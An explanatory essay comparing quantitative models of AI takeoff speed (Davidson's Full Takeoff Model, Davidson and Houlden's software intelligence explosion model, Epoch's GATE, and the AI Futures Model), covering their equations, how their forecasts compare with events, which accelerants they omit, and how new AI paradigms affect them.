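# Factors left out of quantitative models that could make AI takeoff faster

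## What quantitative takeoff models calculate

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from partly automating cognitive work to far exceeding human ability. People have disagreed for years about how long it will last. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for an intelligence explosion that might take years or seconds. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom thought AI could plausibly go from human-level to superintelligent in days or weeks. Sceptics such as Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect any burst of self-improvement to end early.

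Earlier arguments about takeoff speed were mostly in prose. A quantitative takeoff model puts the argument into equations, so anyone who disagrees has to say which number is wrong. The inputs include spending on chips, the number of researchers and how quickly good ideas run out, and the output is how long takeoff lasts. Each model has its own definition of when takeoff starts and ends, so a three-year takeoff in one is not the same event as a three-year takeoff in another.

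### Distance divided by speed

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, is now mainly of historical interest, but it is the easiest takeoff model to follow and later modellers borrowed much of its structure. It measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from the switch and could complete it within a year if they made it a priority. AI can automate a task only if it can perform it and there are enough chips to run as many copies as the work needs. Davidson estimated that AI at the 20% point could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, because human labour earns roughly half of the $100 trillion total and 20% of that half is $10 trillion.

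Takeoff time is then roughly distance over speed. Davidson measured both in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a 2025 algorithm gets as much out of one arithmetic operation as a 2020 algorithm got out of ten, each operation counts as ten. For the largest training run in the world:

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars

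Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Better algorithms, better chips and bigger budgets all push along the same line.

Davidson's best guess for the distance was that AI that can do every task would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI that can do a fifth of them. He had only weak evidence for this, from biology and machine learning, and thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

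To estimate takeoff speed, he began with a toy model in which nobody puts the AI to work. Effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by 0.4 once developers can no longer increase the share of the world's AI chips used in a single training run. At the average rate of about 0.5, growth of four orders of magnitude takes eight years. When he modelled human investment and its bottlenecks more carefully, the estimate rose to twelve years.

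He then added the feedback from AI to its own development. AI that can do part of the research adds labour to software and chip design, which raises two of the three factors in the identity. This produces better AI, which can do more of the research. AI also makes the economy larger, so there is more money for the third factor. Including this feedback cut the calculated time from twelve years to five.

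Finally, Davidson ran the model many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges (a Monte Carlo analysis). The median takeoff lasted about three years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. The median was below five years for two reasons. First, if full automation needs little computation, the gap before it cannot be large, which reduces the typical gap to about 3.3 orders of magnitude. Second, in some runs AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so the feedback starts early.

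GATE, released by the research group Epoch AI in 2025, also has AI taking over a growing share of tasks as effective compute rises. The threshold for full automation and the gap between partial and full automation are again inputs. Davidson's model also takes assumptions about how fast spending will grow as inputs, whereas in GATE an economy-wide investor chooses spending by weighing consumption now against output later, so expected returns from automation lead to earlier investment. GATE produces curves for investment, output and the share of tasks that AI performs, and users can read the length of takeoff from the last curve. With its median parameters, GATE projects that AI will first be able to do all the tasks in 2034.

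### The feedback as an equation

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, left out most of these components to focus on one part of the loop. They measure progress from full research automation, the point at which AI can do all the work of human AI researchers. For example, they suppose that a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They calculate how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would fit into a single year, rather than the time to a fixed endpoint. They hold the supply of computation constant, so only software improves.

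Software here means every source of AI progress other than more computation. S stands for its level. S doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI, or when the AI improves by an amount that is worth as much to research. The law of motion is:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

L = d × S

The first line gives how fast software improves, the second combines labour and computation into the research input R, and the third makes labour proportional to software, since AI now supplies the labour. The constants a, b, c and d only fit the model to the initial growth rates, so the argument depends on the other symbols.

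| Symbol | Meaning | Median |
|---|---|---|
| L | Cognitive labour that goes into improving software | grows with S |
| C | Experiment compute: the computation that researchers use to test ideas | constant |
| α | Weight of labour, as against experiment compute, in the research input | 0.5 |
| λ | Parallel penalty: the exponent below 1 that makes many researchers working at once less productive than their number suggests | 0.6 |
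| β | How much harder improvements become to find as software gets better | 0.25 |
| r = λα/β | Returns to software research: how many times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden's calculation of the initial speed-up illustrates the parallel penalty. Thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace of software progress by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. Making every researcher think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because faster thinking avoids the inefficiency of having more people work in parallel. Together, the two changes multiply the pace by about 15. Surveys of researchers gave them figures from 10 to 28. They settled on a median of 8, within a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI will already have made some of the easy gains.

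Whether progress speeds up or slows down after the jump depends on r. With C constant and L proportional to S, the research input R grows as S^α. Substituting this into the first line and dividing both sides by S gives a software growth rate proportional to S^(λα − β). If r is above 1, meaning λα is larger than β, the exponent is positive, so every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates by itself. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential.

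Each doubling takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before. With the median values, this factor is 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, so progress accelerates gently, with each doubling taking about 3% less time than the last. If λα stays at 0.3, each doubling takes 11% less time when r is 2.4 and 15% more when r is 0.6.

If r stayed above 1, the model would predict infinite software progress in finite time. Davidson and Houlden therefore set a ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point and lower r by a fixed amount with each doubling of software, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling.

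The value of 1.2 for r comes from a series of adjustments. Epoch's data on computer vision suggest that efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. Davidson and Houlden double this figure because efficiency gains also make AI more capable, then raise it to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because experiment compute stops growing, to 1.7 because the scale of hardware also stops growing, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen with time. Several of these adjustments are larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1, so they give r a range of 0.4 to 3.6. This leaves about a 60% chance that software progress accelerates at all after the first jump.

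Their headline results are a probability of about 60% that at least three years of progress fit into one year, and about 20% for ten years. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so fitting three years of overall progress into one requires software to advance at a steady six times its recent pace, and fitting in ten years requires twenty times. About 60% of their range for the initial jump in pace, which they spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, lies above six, and about 17% lies above twenty. The one-year results are therefore close to what the initial jump alone would give, and r has little effect on them. Over shorter spans, r matters more. Ten years of progress in four months would require sixty times the recent pace, which is beyond any initial jump in the range, but the simulations still gave it a 12% probability. The most abrupt outcomes require r above 1.

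### Coders, researchers and taste

The fourth model, the AI Futures Model, starts earlier. It was published in December 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025. Takeoff in this model begins at the Automated Coder milestone, when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the group's version of full research automation. Takeoff ends at superintelligence, which the group defines as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

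The inputs include projections of computation and research staff, plus a trend used to date the first milestone, the Automated Coder. At first this trend was the time horizon, which the evaluation nonprofit METR uses to measure how long a coding task AI can complete. Nobody knew what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. In the simple version of the uplift method, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's medians in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

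Once AI writes all the code, research taste matters most, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The AI Futures model estimates how quickly taste improves and compares that with how quickly ideas get harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, each doubling takes less time than the last, even without more chips. This is much the same condition as r above 1, but the evidence is different, because Davidson and Houlden extrapolate from trends in efficiency. With Lifland's parameters, the December version of the model gave a 26% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. An August update added the time it takes to train a new model before software improvements take effect, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

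### The forecasts against events

No one can yet check the takeoff durations, since none of these takeoffs has happened, but the run-up to takeoff can be checked.

The Full Takeoff Model underestimated the pace of AI progress, more because of its inputs than its equations. Its median date for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks was 2043. Computation and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and the same equations with newer data give a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

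*AI 2027* erred the other way. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found quantitative measures moving at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and later raised that to about 75%. By then they had already corrected for optimism in the December 2025 model, which put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor had. They reversed much of that correction over the following year. Kokotajlo (2026) reported in April that his median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

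METR spent eleven weeks with internal data and staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to produce its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out in November. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the assessors estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

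A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons from the same identity as Davidson in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026). Software is only one factor in effective compute, so it must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Labour is only about half of the input to software research, so its speed-up must be roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner.

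The squaring step depends on the assumption that α is 0.5. For a software speed-up of 2.5, an α of 0.7 would require less than four times the labour, and an α of 0.3 would require more than twenty times. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, which fits, but self-reports are weak evidence. Staff reported 4 in April, while a METR study of developers in February had found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers enthusiastic about AI were less likely to take part.

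Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's estimates to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had given a probability of under 4% to a speedup that large by November. Among the simulated histories that matched it, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Their own judgement is less extreme, but all of them now expect that milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

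How wrong the model was depends on how accurate the 1.7 estimate is. METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The public version also omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. If the acceleration was near 1.1, the model was barely wrong, but if it was near the middle of the range, the model was already predicting progress that was too slow by November, despite having been revised in August.

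Davidson and Houlden's probabilities of 60% and 20% remain untested, since people still do part of the research. But one of their inputs now looks different. They assumed that full automation would make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than it was from 2020 to 2024. If Cotra is right about Anthropic, partial automation has already doubled the pace, so either the total speed-up will be well above 2 or much of it will have happened before full automation. Davidson and Houlden also ran a variant with that kind of gradual build-up, and found that three years of progress in one year was still likely and ten years of progress in one was still unlikely.

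## How a model can leave an accelerant out, and what that costs in time

All four models leave out accelerants that could speed up takeoff, and the modellers mostly say so. A model can leave an accelerant out in several ways, and each needs a different correction. Someone has to add an accelerant that is missing altogether, but adding one that is already in the data counts it twice and makes the forecast worse.

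### Absent, constant, capped or already counted

Some accelerants are left out because the equations have no term for them. In Davidson's Open Philanthropy report, developers reach full automation by improving and scaling up present methods, so the model can't represent a new paradigm, meaning a way of building AI whose advantage cannot be written as a constant saving of computation. None of the four models has a term for the theft of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. To correct for a missing factor, a forecaster has to guess how likely the event is and how much it would matter, and the existing inputs give little help with either.

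Other models include the quantity but hold it constant, as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* does with computation. Davidson and Houlden call this assumption conservative, since chips will probably keep accumulating. A milder version lets the quantity change over time, but on a fixed path that nothing else in the model can affect. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the number of workers follows such a path in Davidson's model. The AI Futures Project also uses fixed projections of computation. Its August 2026 forecasts still used projections from December 2025, although Halstead had since come to expect more spending on AI infrastructure. These omissions are the easiest to correct, because one can change the numbers and rerun the model.

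A modeller can also let a quantity grow but cap it. In the Full Takeoff Model, spending on the largest training run cannot exceed about 1% of world output, and AI systems working on software can use at most about 20% of the world's computation. A cap limits the size of the omission. Removing the second cap, for example, would let those systems use at most about five times as much computation. A cap also has no effect if the simulation never reaches it, and Davidson notes that full automation typically arrives before training runs reach his spending limit.

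*GATE* (2025), Epoch's paper on its model, also caps how far giving an AI more computation while it works on a task can make up for a smaller training run. In the paper's worked example, up to a hundred times more computation per task makes up for a training run ten times smaller. Any further gain requires a larger training run.

When a cap binds, it can make an unlikely outcome impossible in the model. Davidson and Houlden's ceiling on software is at most 16 years of progress away at recent rates, so with computation constant, none of their simulations can fit 30 years of progress into one year, whatever the other inputs. They say that this would take either 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or, more plausibly, a major paradigm shift.

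Finally, the accelerant may be hidden inside a trend that the modeller extrapolates. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. They start from Epoch's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. They shorten this to six months to include post-training enhancements, which improve a trained model or its use without training a new one from scratch. Then they halve it to count gains in capability, as they did for r. Their equations have no separate symbol for post-training enhancements, but the three-month figure and r both include them.

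Going from eight or nine months to six means that these enhancements supply between a quarter and a third of the growth in training efficiency. If they arrived twice as fast, efficiency would grow 25% to 33% faster. Doubling the whole pace because the model has no symbol for them would overstate the effect by a factor of three to four. A correction should count only gains beyond the past rate.

The table shows how each model treats the most commonly proposed accelerants. "Modelled" means that events inside the model can change the quantity.

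| Accelerant | Full Takeoff Model | Davidson and Houlden | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI paradigms | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Gains that need no retraining | Partly capped, partly in the trend | In the trend | Capped | In the trend |
| Skills that one copy learns and others receive | Absent | Only in the ceiling | Absent | Absent |
| Unused capacity in existing chips | Absent | Constant | Absent | Fixed path |
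| Existing hardware switched to AI research | Capped | Constant | Partly modelled | Fixed path |
| Surges of spending | Capped | Constant | Modelled, at rising cost | Fixed path |
| AI-driven chip design and production | Partly modelled | Constant | Only through spending | Fixed path |
| Stolen weights | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

A few cells need explaining. Davidson and Houlden allow for AI copies that share their internal states directly instead of talking, and guess that this could add a factor of 3 to 10. But they use that figure only to estimate how far away the ceiling is, so it doesn't affect the initial pace. The Full Takeoff Model includes AI's help with chip design, but in the model AI affects the number of chips made only through spending. In GATE, the investor who runs the economy can move chips freely between training and running AI, so no reserve of idle chips builds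 up to be switched over later.

GATE also leaves out unused chip capacity. The paper's cost benchmark is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second, and the yearly figure is calculated as if the chip ran at that rate all year. Real chips run below that rate much of the time.

### Converting a multiplier into months

Accelerants also differ in how they change a model's equations. A one-off multiplier raises an input without changing its later growth rate, as when a company takes over a rival's data centres. A faster growth rate has a small effect at first, which compounds into a large one. Other accelerants change the exponent that sets how strongly progress feeds back on itself, or the ceiling on how far progress can go.

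A one-off multiplier is the easiest to convert into time. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute in AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, multiplying effective compute by m brings every later level forward by log10(m) years. Doubling it saves about 3.6 months, tripling it almost six months, and multiplying it by ten a full year. GATE's allowance for extra computation per task, in the worked example above, is therefore equivalent to one year of growth at this rate.

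A multiplier saves less time if progress is already fast when it arrives. Davidson calculated that progress would run at half an order of magnitude a year if nobody put AI to work. At that rate, doubling effective compute saves more than seven months. If AI is already making progress six times as fast as the recent rate, the same doubling saves about eighteen days.

It also matters whether the multiplier arrives before takeoff or during it. If effective compute doubles before takeoff starts, takeoff begins and ends sooner but takes about as long. Davidson's estimates for the share of the world's AI chips used in a single training run illustrate this. In 2023 he thought developers could still raise this share by three or four orders of magnitude, but he expected only one or two to remain by 2030. Any increase made before takeoff would no longer be available to speed it up.

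Some factors that look like multipliers make growth faster instead. The *GATE* paper points out that better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only chips bought afterwards. A new chip design that is twice as efficient therefore takes years to double the world's computation. Increases in hardware research spending act even more slowly in Davidson's Open Philanthropy report, where chip efficiency depends on cumulative spending. If annual spending growth rises from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to grow at even 10% a year.

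The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years, while Davidson's report gives 2.9, though both results nominally come from the same model. The difference of more than eight months is over twice the time that doubling effective compute saves at the recent rate.

### Ten doublings of software

The conversion above takes the speed of progress as given, but after full research automation the speed itself depends on the inputs. Davidson and Houlden's law of motion and median values provide a worked example, assuming r stays at 1.2 and there is no ceiling.

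Software was doubling every three months, and full automation makes progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes 3/8 of a month, or about eleven days. Each doubling then takes 2^(−0.05) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings take

(3/8) × (1 − 2^(−0.5)) / (1 − 2^(−0.05)) ≈ 3.2 months

Ten doublings are as useful as having about a thousand times as many copies of the AI. At the old pace, they would have taken thirty months.

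Suppose the company's computation doubles on the first day and stays at that level. The company can run twice as many AI researchers and give them twice as much experiment compute, so the research input R doubles. The pace of software progress is proportional to R^λ, so with λ at 0.6 it rises by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The ten doublings now take 2.1 months instead of 3.2. Doubling only the researchers, or only the experiment compute, raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 1.23, and the ten doublings take 2.6 months.

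The paper also gives a slightly different formula in the passage on the initial speed-up. In that version, the parallel penalty applies to researchers but not to experiments, so doubling all computation raises the pace by 2^0.8, or 1.7, and the ten doublings take 1.9 months. The paper doesn't establish which version is right. The difference is small here but grows with the size of the multiplier. A hundredfold increase in computation gives a speed-up of 40 under this formula and 16 under the other.

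Neither version includes the fact that twice the chips can also train a model with twice the effective compute. That doubling equals 3.6 months of progress under the earlier conversion, in addition to the faster research.

Extra computation helps much less if it arrives gradually. If computation doubles steadily over a year instead of on the first day, the ten doublings take about 3.1 months, which saves around five days. Most of the doublings are over by the time the new chips are running. So in a fast software takeoff, accelerants that make existing resources available at once matter far more than accelerants that build new ones. If progress is slower than in this case, or more doublings are needed, new resources have time to matter as much.

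Changing an exponent, by contrast, has little effect at the start and a large effect later. If r is 2.4 instead of 1.2 and λα stays at 0.3, ten doublings take 2.3 months, slightly longer than with doubled computation. Twenty doublings take 3.0 months, compared with 3.6 with doubled computation and 5.5 in the original case.

The ceiling matters even less at first. With a ceiling 37 doublings (eleven orders of magnitude) away, the ten doublings take 3.4 months instead of 3.2. Its effect shows up in the extreme outcomes. For the variant in which AI's help builds up gradually, Davidson and Houlden raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away. The chance of three years of progress in one year rose only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of ten years in one rose from 17% to 32%. They attribute this to the more aggressive inputs.

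### How modellers correct their own results

None of the modellers treats the model's output as a final forecast. In his Open Philanthropy report, Davidson adjusted the output in two ways, both based on his own judgment. He added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI capabilities might jump. He gave about a 6% chance to a jump, somewhere around the human range, equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, because people take time to put AI to use and to move to other work, and developers have to gather data and do other tasks that the model leaves out.

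The two corrections almost cancel at the median, which went from 2.9 years to 3, but the extremes moved a lot. The fastest tenth of takeoffs went from under 0.8 years to under 0.3, and the slowest tenth from over 12.5 years to over 20. So Davidson thought that the missing factors made his model's range of takeoff times too narrow, but not too slow or too fast on the whole.

Lifland expected a faster takeoff than the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model predicts. He raised the probability of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer to have an effect than software does, so the three-year figure rose much more, though he thought they might matter even within one year. He also expected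 companies with vast amounts of AI labour to turn to research that needs less computation. He thought that correcting unknown mistakes in the model would, on balance, make its predicted takeoff slower, but he gave the missing accelerants more weight.

Lifland and Kokotajlo both still adjusted towards faster takeoff in the AI Futures Project's August update. Halstead adjusted more mechanically, giving each simulated history a maximum takeoff length drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He did this because he thought automated hardware research would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. He then gave a quarter of the histories a minimum of six months, to allow for AI research steps that have to happen in sequence and that an idealised model might miss. Halstead's corrections narrow the range of takeoff lengths from both ends, whereas Davidson's widen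 it. Both think the slow end depends heavily on factors outside the equations, though they disagree about which ones.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised a more basic objection to GATE in a review titled *Comments from Ryan* (Epoch AI). He liked how it modelled companies earning money from automation and investing it in chip factories. But he could not see how it handled the questions he thought mattered most: how returns to software research fall near the limits, how AI gets better at research with more training, and whether AI could change how fast people build chip factories. As far as he could tell, the assumptions were "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance", in speed or in quality. He had spent about three hours on the paper and skimmed parts of it.

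The *GATE* paper answers some of this, since its model does limit software and hardware efficiency as they approach theoretical maxima. Greenblatt's complaint about research ability looks right, because the input to research in GATE's equations is money. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person therefore helps mainly by enlarging the economy that pays for research. On chip factories, Epoch has the opposite worry to Greenblatt's. GATE already makes computation more expensive the faster the economy expands it, but the paper warns that electricity and chip manufacturing could hold back growth in ways this does not fully capture.

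Greenblatt also tried the online version. Its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median, and he suspected that no choice of inputs would reproduce his view. If he is right, GATE can't be corrected by trimming implausible simulated histories, as Halstead's model could be, because the histories Greenblatt finds most plausible are not among its simulations.

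## New AI paradigms and why the models cannot represent them

An ordinary improvement to AI software saves the same share of computation whether the training run is small or enormous. If a better training method reaches the same performance with half the computation, modelers can enter it in a takeoff model as a doubling of software. They can't do this for a new paradigm, because the share it saves isn't constant.

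*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives a precise way to distinguish efficiency gains from new paradigms. It compares an old method with a new one using a function f(C), where the new method with C/f(C) of computation performs as well as the old method with C. An efficiency gain has the same f(C) at every scale. For a new paradigm, f(C) changes with scale, or has no value because the old method would never reach that performance with any amount of computation.

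The move from LSTMs to transformers fits this definition. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. A transformer, the 2017 architecture behind today's language models, compares all the words in a passage with one another. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that the ratio would be about 77 at the computing budgets of 2017.

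The definition also includes changes that nobody would call a paradigm. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most extra computation on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the amount of training text should grow just as fast as model size. Following the newer advice doesn't change the architecture, but it reduces the computation needed for large training runs by a factor that grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that factor at 3.7 for 2023 compute budgets. So whether a change counts as a paradigm matters less to a forecaster than how steeply f(C) rises over the range of C that takeoff will cover.

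Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, is harder to classify. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's 2023 report thought it a qualitative advance that measures of algorithmic efficiency can't capture, because the model is in effect doing a different task. Ho and Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, later estimated that the improvement from reasoning is worth about ten times as much training computation, though reasoning models cost much more to run. Nobody has measured whether that factor stays constant as models get larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives a reason to think it grows. Developers train reasoning by rewarding correct answers, and a model that is too small almost never produces one.

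The clearest case is an AI that works like the human brain, though nobody has built one. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that large language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help, however far developers scale them. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI could. If he is right, f(C) is undefined for that task.

### Software as a multiplier or an exponent

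Davidson's Full Takeoff Model multiplies software by physical computation, so f(C) is constant by assumption. The model also assumes that the algorithms of 2020 could have produced human-level AI, given enough computation and a few years for experts to experiment with it. This rules out abilities that present methods can never reach. Davidson and Houlden likewise measure all progress in effective compute. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* they accept that this understates the chance of two extremes, that superhuman AI discovers a radically different kind of progress or that present methods stop improving soon after AI research is fully automated.

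The reviewer of Davidson's report proposed changing the equation so that software is an exponent on computation instead of a multiplier. The evidence came from models of speech. Droppo and Elibol had found in 2021 that a model's error, above a floor that neither architecture can get below, falls as computation to the power −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for transformers. The two curves cross at C₀, about 3.5 × 10^18 operations. For equal performance,

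(C_LSTM / C₀)^0.167 = (C_transformer / C₀)^0.197

C_LSTM / C₀ = (C_transformer / C₀)^1.18

The transformer's saving is therefore (C/C₀)^0.18, where C is the computation the transformer itself uses. At 10^24 operations, roughly the size of the largest training runs when the reviewer was writing, the saving is about tenfold. At 10^36, Davidson's median estimate for training human-level AI with 2020 algorithms, it is about 1,400-fold. The saving grows by a factor of about 150 over those 12 orders of magnitude, and a constant multiplier would leave out this growth. The reviewer thought a change of this size might come every five to ten years, and three of them would combine to a factor of several million.

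Most of this growth would make takeoff start earlier without making it shorter. In Davidson's best guess, takeoff covers only the last four of the 12 orders of magnitude. If a developer crossed all four by adding computation, an exponent of 1.18 would reduce them to 3.4 and shorten takeoff by about 15%. The effect is much larger if someone discovers the architecture during takeoff, because the whole saving available at that scale then arrives at once.

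### What past progress came from

For text, Gundlach and colleagues found a larger change in exponent than the reviewer used. Their exponents are 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers, a ratio of 1.39. With that ratio, the reviewer's calculation gives a saving that grows about 45,000-fold over 12 orders of magnitude, and takeoff shrinks from four orders of magnitude to 2.9.

I would not put much weight on the 45,000.

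The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning. Several earlier studies found that architecture hardly affects the exponent. The estimated efficiency gain is also very sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 3,360-fold, but if the gap is a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be from about 500-fold to 36,000-fold.

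The direction of the result is more certain than its size. An earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues put the gain over the same period at 22,000-fold, which looks like a steady stream of improvements. When Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small transformer, they found that most contributed less than a factor of two, and that the combined gain was smaller than the product of the individual gains. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the 3,360-fold gain. For a tiny training run of 10^16 operations, all the progress since 2012 amounts to a gain of only about 20-fold.

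A trend fitted to those years therefore already includes the effect of one new paradigm, the transformer, spread over a decade. A forecaster should add only the effects of paradigms that are larger, more frequent or more sudden.

Scale-dependent progress also weakens the case for an explosion with computation held constant. Davidson and Houlden lowered r from 3 to 1.7 to allow for a fixed scale of hardware. They multiplied by 9/16 because efficiency in image recognition had doubled every 16 months at a fixed level of performance, compared with every 9 months on Epoch's measure. The language results suggest a larger correction. A 20-fold gain is 4.3 doublings and a 3,360-fold gain is 11.7, so the ratio is 0.37 instead of 0.56. With that ratio, and the same later allowance for worsening returns, r is about 0.8 instead of 1.2, and progress slows after full research automation. This calculation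 is rough because it relies on training runs a million times smaller than those of 2023 and ignores everything after the main training run.

Forethought points out that the same evidence could support the opposite conclusion. If each scale of computation makes its own set of algorithms available, past progress is little guide to what researchers would find at 10^32 operations. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, may be an example. Gundlach and colleagues count them as a constant twofold saving, but Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold saving at 10^22 operations and another that found a 20-fold saving at 10^20, and in both the saving grew with scale.

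An algorithm of this kind becomes more valuable as computation grows. It might save a factor of 3 today and a factor of 100 in a few years, so a late discovery could produce a jump. But it also becomes harder to miss. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers would notice.

### How far software is from its limits

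A new paradigm could cause a sudden leap in takeoff only if far more efficient learning is possible and the gain comes all at once. The human brain is the main evidence that such learning is possible. Davidson and Houlden use an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, and assume that the first AI to fully automate AI research will need 10^28. The AI would then learn 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. They call this a toy calculation and widen their estimate of the gap to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

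Both numbers are uncertain. The 10^28 figure is an assumption, and if full automation comes at 10^27, the gap shrinks to three orders of magnitude. The reviewer distrusted estimates of the brain's computation altogether, and thought artificial networks might match the brain with 1% as many connections as the cortex has.

Human learning is probably not the limit either. Davidson and Houlden list ways to improve on it, with a guess for each:

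| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Enough data for the number of connections | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the traits that make some people cleverer | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
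| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these items come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10 because some of them probably overlap. Adding the gap between AI and people gives their range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

The largest item depends on whether the brain, like language models, learns most efficiently from about 20 pieces of data per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but receives only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, assuming one piece a second. If the rule doesn't apply to brains, the item shrinks by up to five orders of magnitude.

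The first three rows, all about data, account for up to 8.5 of the 14 orders of magnitude. Developers can improve data gradually without a new paradigm, so a distant limit is weak evidence for a jump. Davidson and Houlden are also cautious, because the largest gain they could find in Epoch's work was a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training GPT-2.

### Whether the gain would arrive at once

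Byrnes makes the most direct case for a sudden gain. He thinks there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that the human cortex proves it exists. In his view, the cortex is a roughly uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units, though nobody yet knows how it works. The design of the whole brain fits in a small genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Humans later invented farming, science and rockets without further redesign of the brain.

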